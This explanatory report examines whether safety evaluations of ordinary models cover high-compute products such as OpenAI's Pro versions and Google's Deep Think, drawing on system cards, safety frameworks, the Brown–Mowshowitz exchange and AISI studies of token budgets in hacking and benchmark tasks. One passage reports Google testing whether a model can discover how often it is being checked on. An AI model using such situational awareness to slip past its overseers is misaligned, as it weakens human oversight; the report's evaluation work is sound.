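For a tester with an answer key, ten tries with the ordinary model are close to a full substitute for Pro. They may cost no more than one Pro answer, since OpenAI charged ten times as much per token for o1-pro and o3-pro as for the ordinary models. GPT-5.4 Pro reached the same score with one answer per problem. That is an advantage for a mathematician working on an open problem, who has no answer key, even if the underlying model is the same.

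Human preferences suggest that o3-pro has a more modest lead over o3 on everyday work. *OpenAI debuts o3-pro* reports that reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3, which cost a tenth as much, for 64.9% of queries on scientific analysis, 64.3% on data analysis, 62.7% on programming and 66.7% on personal writing. Preference is a weak test of ability, because a reader may like a fuller answer that is no more correct.

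In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe accidentally running GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biological research tasks, while testing another company's model. The run cost $6,000, and they noticed a large improvement. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. Because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 eight weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro came out, they guessed that Pro had been the best available model for some sensitive biology tasks for at least two months. The result is weak evidence for the size of Pro's lead over the ordinary GPT-5.2, because it comes from a single benchmark and compares Pro with a competitor's model.

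The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, gives a broader estimate. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year, so one point is worth about 24 days of progress (365 ÷ 15). The scores below are unconfirmed readings of Epoch AI's table, so the estimate is provisional.

| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Gap in points | Gap in days |
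|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 148.0 | 0.9 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 154.7 | 0.9 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 157.9 | 1.7 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 161.3 | 2.7 | 66 |

If the scores are right, Pro was on average about a month ahead of the ordinary model, and its lead had grown to about two months by GPT-5.5. Outside testers who could run only the ordinary model would have had a slightly outdated picture of what OpenAI's models could do.

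The table probably overstates the typical gap, because Epoch AI lists only models that set a record and so omits any Pro model whose extra computation brought no improvement over the ordinary version. Testers may also have run the Pro models on fewer benchmarks, which would make their scores less certain. If those benchmarks were mostly hard mathematics and science, where extra reasoning helps most, the scores may be too high. An average over many benchmarks can also hide a large lead in one field, so a Pro model whose overall lead equals a month of general progress could be much further ahead on Tier 4 or in biology.

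### Whether the ordinary model's safety tests cover Pro

That possibility matters for safety because OpenAI usually tests the ordinary model and applies the results to Pro. It published no separate system card for o3-pro. In a comment under the post Mahajan co-wrote, a reader quotes OpenAI's explanation that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and that the o3 card therefore contained the full safety details.

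Two critics objected at the time. Miles Brundage, who had previously worked on policy at OpenAI, argued that the point of a system card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz said the results were presumably different for o3-pro, and he wanted to see them on the charts.

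The case for OpenAI's practice is that anyone with API access can call the ordinary model many times and have it choose the best answer. If the model is safe in a malicious user's scaffold, it should also be safe in OpenAI's. But this holds only if safety testers push the ordinary model about as hard as such a user would, and whether they do varies by field.

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests come fairly close to testing Pro. For GPT-5, OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, so the ordinary model got credit for repeated attempts. For GPT-5.5, it went further to check whether the model had reached Critical, the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. It gave the model a large amount of test-time compute and software that verified each stage of an attack. GPT-5.5 still produced no working exploit of critical severity in the programs tested, according to OpenAI's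 *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). An automatic verifier helps more than Pro's own judgement about which answer is best, so testing Pro alone would probably have added little.

One GPT-5 result is a reason for caution about using one setting to predict another. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, the ordinary gpt-5-thinking completed none of five scenarios without hints, in 30 attempts at each. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini completed one of them twice. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking typically worked at shorter length, which suggests that how a model uses its effort can matter more than its size. The result doesn't tell us how GPT-5 Pro would have done, because Pro's parallel reasoning differs from one longer run.

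OpenAI called the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro setting and did not repeat most tests. It did run its biological evaluations on Pro, because gpt-5-thinking was near the threshold for High capability, the level below Critical, and OpenAI acknowledged that parallel computation can raise scores. The evaluations gave no sign of a large jump in capability. On three of them, OpenAI names another system as the best: o3 on specialist knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down, ChatGPT agent on finding errors in published protocols, and gpt-5-thinking on finding errors in unpublished ones.

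The difference between the ordinary and Pro versions is clearer for GPT-5.5. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro 39.26%, so the Pro setting added about five times as many points as the new model did. On the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 stayed below the experts' 80%, not counting refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%. A reader who saw only the ordinary model's results would have concluded that OpenAI's best product was still below expert level.

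Neither result changed how OpenAI classified the model. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate if the biochemistry score rose by 30 points, and Pro's total gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was 8.29. It was also already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology, with the corresponding safeguards. Separate tests of Pro matter most when the ordinary model is just below a threshold, because a few points could then decide which safeguards apply. OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro for this reason. For GPT-5.5, it kept the general policy and promised separate tests where it judged that the Pro setting could materially affect the risks. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the arrangement similarly and considers the safety tests rather thin overall.

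The difficulty is that OpenAI itself decides whether a Pro model needs separate safety tests. It released GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Mahajan and a co-author found no published safety results for either. The system card released with GPT-5.4 Pro covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests also applied to it. They revised their post after readers pointed out that Pro was probably the same model as GPT-5.4 Thinking with a scaffold, but they kept their main objection that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had checked, as it did for GPT-5 Pro, if the model needed separate biological tests. They proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation test such products soon after release. Because the API was open,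 they saw cost as the main obstacle to this testing.

OpenAI has since begun plotting performance against reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. The plots in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show whether a dangerous ability is still rising at the highest effort setting. They do not show what Pro adds, because pro mode is a separate setting, and a model at maximum effort may still improve in pro mode. The relevant document for GPT-6 Pro is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), since Astra is the underlying model.

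## Gemini 3 Deep Think and the dispute over separate safety testing

In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of Deep Think and published its benchmark scores without any safety results. Critics argued that the jump in ability warranted a safety report. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that anyone could get at least as much ability by building a scaffold around existing models, and that the real problem was safety tests that ignore how much computation a user can buy. The new version ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google added to its API a week later, but Brown and Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered him, both seem to have assumed that it ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro.

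### From preview to API model

Google announced Gemini 3 Deep Think together with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The company said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was giving safety testers access to Deep Think before subscribers to its Ultra plan. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that this testing was still under way after Gemini 3 Pro came out.

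Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had its own training, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the Gemini 3 version as "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro that helps with complex problems while the model is answering. By that description, Deep Think had become much like OpenAI's Pro versions.

Google upgraded Deep Think on 12 February 2026. Kumari reported in *Gemini 3 Deep Think can now turn sketches into 3D models* that Ultra subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. Google also offered it through the API for the first time, but only to selected researchers, engineers and companies that had applied for early access. Other testers still had to type their questions into the app.

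Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a public preview on 19 February, according to TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to Google, the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the model had first appeared in Deep Think the previous week.

All four systems have a score on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's harder set of visual puzzles:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Who could use it |
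|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | Any developer |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2025 preview | 45.1% | Safety testers, then Ultra subscribers |
| Deep Think, February 2026 upgrade | 84.6% | Ultra subscribers and selected API users |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | Any developer |

The 2025 preview of Deep Think cost about 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro for a gain of 14 points, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.96 per puzzle, so a tester could run it on 100 puzzles for about $96.

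### How much of the jump came from the mode

On 12 February the upgraded Deep Think was 53.5 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best Gemini model that most testers could call. A week later, the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its lead over the best available model to 7.5 points. Deep Think had not changed, so the better underlying model accounts for 46 of the original 53.5 points, or 86%, and extra computation accounts for the rest.

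Deep Think itself improved both models' scores modestly, raising Gemini 3 Pro's by 14 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 7.5. The second gain looks smaller partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro had less room to improve. Deep Think cut Gemini 3 Pro's failures by about a fifth, from 68.9% of puzzles to 54.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about a third, from 22.9% to 15.4%.

Both estimates are rough. The 45.1% score is from a preview, and according to TechInformed, ARC Prize treats leaderboard entries marked "preview" as unofficial and possibly based on incomplete testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also use some of Deep Think's methods, since Google redesigned the model's high thinking setting to behave like a lightweight Deep Think, according to *Gemini update adds a new reasoning tier*. If it does, the 7.5-point gap understates how much these methods improve a model that lacks them.

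Google's own comparison still shows the larger gap. On the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, the company says that the mode runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro but sets its scores beside those of Gemini 3 Pro:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Deep Think, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 14.3% | 81.5% |
| International Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 69.6% | 82.8% |
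| International Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 76.3% | 87.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter physics) | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, search and code | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 81.0% | 81.5% |

Each gap again combines the effects of the newer model and Deep Think mode. Zvi Mowshowitz guesses in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had most of the gains without Deep Think, but he finds it hard to tell because Google chose different benchmarks for the two. Anyone with API access can now run Gemini 3.1 Pro on the missing benchmarks and settle much of the question themselves.

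Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) explains how the company got these numbers. The condensed matter scores are pass@8 for both models, so Deep Think's 11-point lead there cannot come simply from extra attempts, though it could come from the newer model. Google averaged the mathematics scores over four runs, and independent experts judged the answers.

Google also had trouble testing its competitors through their APIs. It left out GPT-5.2's score on one programming test because requests kept timing out, and Claude Opus 4.6's scores on two olympiads because the model returned empty answers.

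### A release without a safety report

Google's evaluation document for the upgrade covers only benchmarks. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card. Given the "dramatic jump in capabilities", he wrote, it would be "nuts" if Google had not produced one. He also worried that developers would learn to stay silent if companies drew criticism for publishing their risks but escaped it by publishing nothing.

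The main source for Google's response is Mowshowitz, who says the company corrected its initial statement but does not quote either version or say what was wrong with the first. According to his summary, Google's corrected position was that the increase in capability did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, but that the company had run additional safety tests anyway and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run the tests, but he thought it unacceptable to claim that they were not required and to publish the results only after release.

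Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the results and says that Google followed its framework's protocols in conducting "a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro (focusing on Deep Think mode)". This weakens the charge that Google had skipped the testing, but not the complaint about timing, because subscribers had been using the mode for about a week when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

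Google had handled each version of Deep Think differently:

| Version | Where the safety results appeared | What Google reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Its own model card | Results for each risk, often compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2025 | The Gemini 3 Pro card | Two sentences calling the results consistent with the original assessment |
| February 2026 upgrade | The Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Short results for each risk, compared with the same model without Deep Think only for cybersecurity |

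The cybersecurity comparison is the most informative part of the new card. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than Gemini 3 Pro at cyberattack tasks, and like its predecessor it reached Google's alert threshold but not the critical capability level above it. Even with a lot of computation, Deep Think's results did not suggest greater ability, and they were considerably worse after Google accounted for the cost. A tester who ran only the API model would therefore have learned about as much about this risk as one with access to Deep Think.

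For the other risks, Google reports results in Deep Think mode without a matching run of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, the average score was 1.27 on a scale that adjusts for human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the human reference solution. As with the ARC-AGI-2 scores, the improvement may come from the new model, the mode or both.

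The manipulation tests showed no such increase. The odds of changing people's beliefs were up to 3.6 times as high with the model as in a comparison without AI, but Gemini 3 Pro had reached the same figure. Google also tested whether the model could discover facts about its own situation, such as how often someone was checking on it. The model succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its results on others were uneven. Google judged it to be below the alert threshold.

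The missing comparison matters most for biological and chemical weapons, where the 2.5 version of Deep Think had seemed to have some ability that the standard model lacked. Google says that Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode can give "highly accurate and actionable information" about weapons but not sufficiently complete instructions for the critical stages. It does not say how the model performs without the mode, so readers cannot tell whether testing through the ordinary API would accurately show the risk.

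Google also places the new model below the alert threshold for these weapons, although it said in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that threshold. Google probably changed its tests or its threshold, perhaps when it adopted a new version of its framework in September 2025, since a newer model is unlikely to have less knowledge of them. The card gives no reason and refers readers to the safety report on the older Gemini 3 Pro for further detail.

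### Brown's argument and Mowshowitz's reply

In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Brown argued that Google's critics were overlooking the main issue, which is that a model no longer has one fixed level of ability. Its performance depends on how much computation the user buys. He said most developers wrote their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra test-time compute had much effect, but that on the hardest tests there is now a "massive difference" between GPT-5.2 at low effort and at extra-high effort.

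Brown therefore argued that abilities far beyond Deep Think's are already available to anyone willing to build a scaffold that uses even more computation, and that holding back one product would not remove them. He proposed that developers estimate what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of computation and a very good scaffold. If they did this for every model, releasing Deep Think would probably not change the risk much compared with Gemini 3 Pro, except by making good scaffolds easier for casual users to get.

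Brown's employer, OpenAI, has an interest in this argument, since it had relied on similar reasoning when it published no separate system card for o3-pro. But his proposal would also demand much more of OpenAI. In *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), his slides for a Stanford lecture, he calls current safety evaluations "broken". He says they typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million running a model, 100,000 times as much.

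No developer can routinely run every safety test on a $10 million budget, and even Brown's $1,000, which is ten times $100, is 10,000 times smaller than that. He therefore wants developers to measure performance at several budgets and extrapolate to higher ones. Brown also proposes that safety frameworks account for realistic high-compute use in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a talk at a machine learning conference.

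Such projections can be too high or too low. Brown's slides show that the score of Minerva, a mathematics model, rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting among many solutions, but the gains flattened out before 100 solutions. A projection from the first few solutions would have been too high, while a tester who tried only voting could have underestimated what the model could do with a better scaffold. Brown also admits that there may be no way to know how an agent designed to run for months behaves except by running it for months.

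Mowshowitz, who then believed that only the scaffold was new, replied that someone had to test the model and scaffold together, however good Google's scaffold was. If it was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar scaffold before release, and other developers should have done the same with Claude and ChatGPT. If it was appreciably better, it needed its own tests.

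Mowshowitz also disputed the claim that putting a scaffold in a product changes little. He argued that much of the difficulty of using more computation is working out how to use it well. If a company does that work, so that anyone with $1,000 can put $1,000 of computation to good use on a question, a malicious user can do substantially more in practice. He thinks this matters because developers' safety cases already depend on many imperfect barriers, including most people's not knowing how to get the most out of a model.

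The two men agreed on more than the exchange suggests. Both wanted developers to test ordinary models with strong scaffolds and generous budgets, and Brown had conceded that a product makes scaffolds easier to get. They disagreed about how much the easier access adds to the risk.

### Which premises can be checked

The decisive factual question was whether Deep Think and the API model were the same underneath. Google knew the answer on 12 February, but outsiders had to infer it from the scores until Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared, and at least some of them inferred wrongly. During that week, nobody without early access could have built a scaffold around the new model, because they could not call it.

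The scores also make it unlikely that computation alone could have turned Gemini 3 Pro into the upgraded Deep Think. Google's 2025 preview used 100 times as much computation as Gemini 3 Pro and reached only 45.1%. This does not refute Brown's broader claim, which was not only about Google's models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 68.8% on the same puzzles, and a strong scaffold might have raised its score.

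To test whether outsiders can now match Deep Think, a tester could give Gemini 3.1 Pro a scaffold and the same budget per puzzle, then see whether it reaches Deep Think's 84.6%. Earlier results in mathematics are mixed. With a larger token budget, GPT-5 matched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far below Deep Think on the olympiad even with MathArena's knockout scaffold.

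Brown's claim about small budgets can also be checked, but mainly by developers, because they know what they spent. In its cybersecurity results, Google refers to "high levels of inference" but gives no amount in tokens or dollars. If it published the amount, readers could judge whether its tests used about as much inference as a serious attacker would.

The effect of easier access is the hardest premise to measure, and it probably differs between risks. A skilled hacking group can write its own scaffold, but Google's critical level for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for people with low to medium resources, who are less likely to be able to write one. Mowshowitz's point is therefore strongest for these weapons, the risk for which Google published the least about what Deep Think adds. However, app subscribers face Google's safeguards and a daily limit on prompts. Google could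 learn something from its own records by comparing how often app and API users make dangerous requests.

Experiments cannot settle how much safety information a company owes the public at release. Someone could accept all of Brown's factual claims and still agree with Calvin that Google should have published its results on 12 February.

### What Google's framework required

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version in force in February, commits the company to a risk assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. The company also promises to assess later versions of a model if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which it judges from a broad set of tests, including tests of reasoning.

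On a plain reading, a rise from 45.1% to 84.6% on a reasoning test seems clearly material. Google could point to the provision that steps need not be repeated where an earlier assessment is still appropriate, but it would have needed some evidence that the earlier assessment still applied to a much stronger system. Its additional tests could have provided that evidence, so it is odd to present them as something the framework did not call for.

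Google loosened this commitment two months later. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), better performance now requires a full assessment only if Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. A large benchmark gain would not meet this condition if Google judged it irrelevant to weapons, cyberattacks or the other risks it tracks.

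The 2026 version is also a poor fit for new modes because Google checks for capability increases when it finishes a round of post-training, the training that follows pre-training. A mode that only runs an existing model for longer involves no such training, so the routine check would not catch it. Google partly makes up for this in the same document by adding inference compute to the things it tries to apply in its safety tests, so that the tests cover systems people are likely to build with the model. This is close to what Brown asked for, although Google sets no minimum budget.

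In the disclosure section of the 2026 text, Google says it aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that it may also tell other organisations. Google does not promise the public a report on each release, so neither Calvin nor Mowshowitz could have based a demand for publication on that text.

### What the law adds

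California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require a large developer to publish a transparency report, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If the February upgrade was such a version, the report was due on 12 February. The law lets developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, so Google's wording carries some legal weight. Google's 2026 framework uses the two conditions described above to decide whether there has been "a substantial modification".

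SB 53 also defines frontier models by the computation used to train them, and a mode that only runs longer on each answer adds nothing to that total. The February upgrade is an easier case because it also introduced a newer model.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Google has signed, comes closer to covering modes such as Deep Think. Developers who follow it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. They must update the report when they have reason to think that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. An increase in inference compute is one of the code's examples of a change that can undermine that case. The public gets at most a summary of the report, so compliance with the code would not by itself have given Calvin the document he was looking for.

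### Google's newest high-compute products

The newest version of Deep Think, which Google calls Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, appears to be the February upgrade under another name. Google lists it with the date February 2026 and the same ARC-AGI-2 score of 84.6%. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card is therefore also the relevant safety document for this version.

Google's next high-compute system, Gemini 4 Carbon, is a separate model that spends more tokens than Gemini 4 Argon on exploring a problem and checking its output. Google gave it first to cybersecurity professionals. Two weeks later, on 10 November 2026, it opened Carbon to paying developers and Ultra subscribers at the same time, according to The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers*. This time, API-based testers did not have to wait for a later model or type questions into an app.

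Testers could also afford Carbon, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of November, when both prices were due to double. Google also bills for thinking tokens, so testers pay for the extra computation but can see how much each answer used. They have less access to /swarm, a preview feature in Google's programming application, Antigravity. It splits a project among several models working at once, with Carbon managing them. A tester with only the API would have to build that arrangement independently.

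## How far larger token budgets close the gap

The dispute between Brown and Mowshowitz was partly about whether outsiders can get the abilities of a product such as Deep Think by spending more on a model they can already call. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics and on expert questions from many fields, but hardly moved on medical questions. The study did not include Deep Think or any Pro model, so it does not show whether testers can match those products by spending more.

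### How the models got more room to work

The main experiment ran three versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. In TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and FrontierMath, the models worked with tools on a computer. They answered the questions in HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The researchers added results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests, including some from other models, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran on all seven.

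Each attempt could use up to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three. The caps for the cybersecurity tests were 50 million and 100 million. Token counts include the model's reasoning, and they grow quickly because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model had written. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one the scaffold prompted it to refine its answer or try something different. A second model ended the attempt if it classified three or more submissions as equivalent.

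In the main experiment, each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other five, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. The cybersecurity tests had five attempts per task, always with feedback on success.

McFadyen and colleagues kept these methods simple so other testers could reproduce them. They consider their results a lower bound on what more elaborate scaffolds could achieve. They also limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call and ran OpenAI's models at high effort, although GPT-5.4 has an extra-high setting.

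### Gains on the five main benchmarks

The size of the gain depends on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the usual budget for each benchmark from published tests, converting time and step limits into tokens where necessary. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
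|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |

TerminalBench gained little in total because its budget grew by just over a third. Its rate of improvement was close to FrontierMath's, though a rate calculated over such a short range is rough. Published TerminalBench tests range from about 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens. The table starts from the top of that range, so a tester at the bottom would miss more improvement than it shows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage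 points or a relative increase.

Readers often can't tell which budget lies behind a published score. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit.

The researchers treated a curve as levelled off if, at the token cap, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, but all six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, and most later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

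Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. They solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that the researchers analysed task by task, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. A tester who keeps the same small budget year after year may therefore underestimate new models by more than old ones. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

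### What the extra points cost

On FrontierMath, the six models averaged 62.5% at 10 million tokens. That was a gain of 11.7 points, which implies an average of about 50.8% at 1 million. The study used only the 12 public problems, so the average model went from solving about 6.1 of them to 7.5.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that cybersecurity runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If the average run used its whole budget, it cost about $0.20 per million tokens, but many runs probably stopped sooner, which would make the true price higher. The most expensive run cost less than $1.20 per million tokens if it used its whole budget. These prices are far below the list prices for newly written text, probably because most of the tokens are old text that the model rereads, for which developers usually charge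 less.

At those prices, the additional 9 million tokens cost between $1.80 and $10.80 per attempt, or $108 to $648 for one model's 60 attempts (five at each of 12 problems). The larger budget adds about seven successful attempts (11.7% of 60), at $15 to $93 each. The real cost was probably lower, because few attempts used the whole budget. Without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and only 6% ran out of tokens. Raising the cap further would not help an attempt that had already stopped, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might.

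A university group could afford this test, but the same budget is harder to afford across many tasks and models. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and two other agent products on only 14 problems because of its limited computing budget. Each product had five sessions per problem, with a target of 100 million tokens per session. At that target, the total is 28 billion tokens, or between $5,600 and $33,600 at the prices above. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are straining evaluators generally, and that some said they were getting far less time with models before release.

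### Cyberattacks with up to 100 million tokens

The strongest evidence that small token budgets understate models' abilities comes from cybersecurity. On AISI's suite of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each further gain of the same size takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

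AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. For the best recent models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six tasks take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them with 2.5 million tokens, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the token cap.

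AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for its main trend so that it can compare old and new models, but it acknowledges that the cap understates what current models can do. The cap also makes progress look slower. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

The 100 million token budget was for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. Nobody defends the network, so success does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

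In AISI's first test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

According to AISI, no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks, even by GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview. A serious attacker could easily afford the longest runs, for which McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80.

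But money alone would not have produced these results. Anthropic supplied the Mythos Preview versions to AISI for testing, and the later version did better with the same maximum budget. Three of the five models in the study's data were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low level and Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a task takes a person. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI has checked this only for cybersecurity and software engineering, and token use varies a lot around the trend.

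### One long attempt or ten short ones

Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy run several lines of reasoning at once. McFadyen and colleagues tested whether spreading computation this way helps by comparing one attempt with the full budget to ten independent attempts with a tenth of it each. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Budget above which ten short attempts do better |
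|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

HealthBench normally awards partial credit, so for this comparison the researchers counted any answer above the median score as a success.

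On the two sets of questions, ten short attempts did much better. A model can answer such a question in relatively few tokens, and a fresh start gives it another chance to recall the right fact or find a better approach. The other three benchmarks involve longer work, and there ten short attempts did better only when the total budget was near the cap. With smaller budgets, each attempt probably ended before the model had got far enough.

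Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with several shorter ones. A tester with a fixed budget for a recent model should therefore probably try longer runs first on hard mathematics and several shorter runs first on factual questions. The earlier test, in which ten tries with GPT-5.4 matched one answer from GPT-5.4 Pro, did not hold total computation constant, so its result is consistent with this one.

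### When nobody marks the answers

The ten-attempt scores assume that someone can recognise the right answer. Feedback also sometimes made a large difference in the study's longer attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The researchers found no significant effect of feedback on the other three benchmarks.

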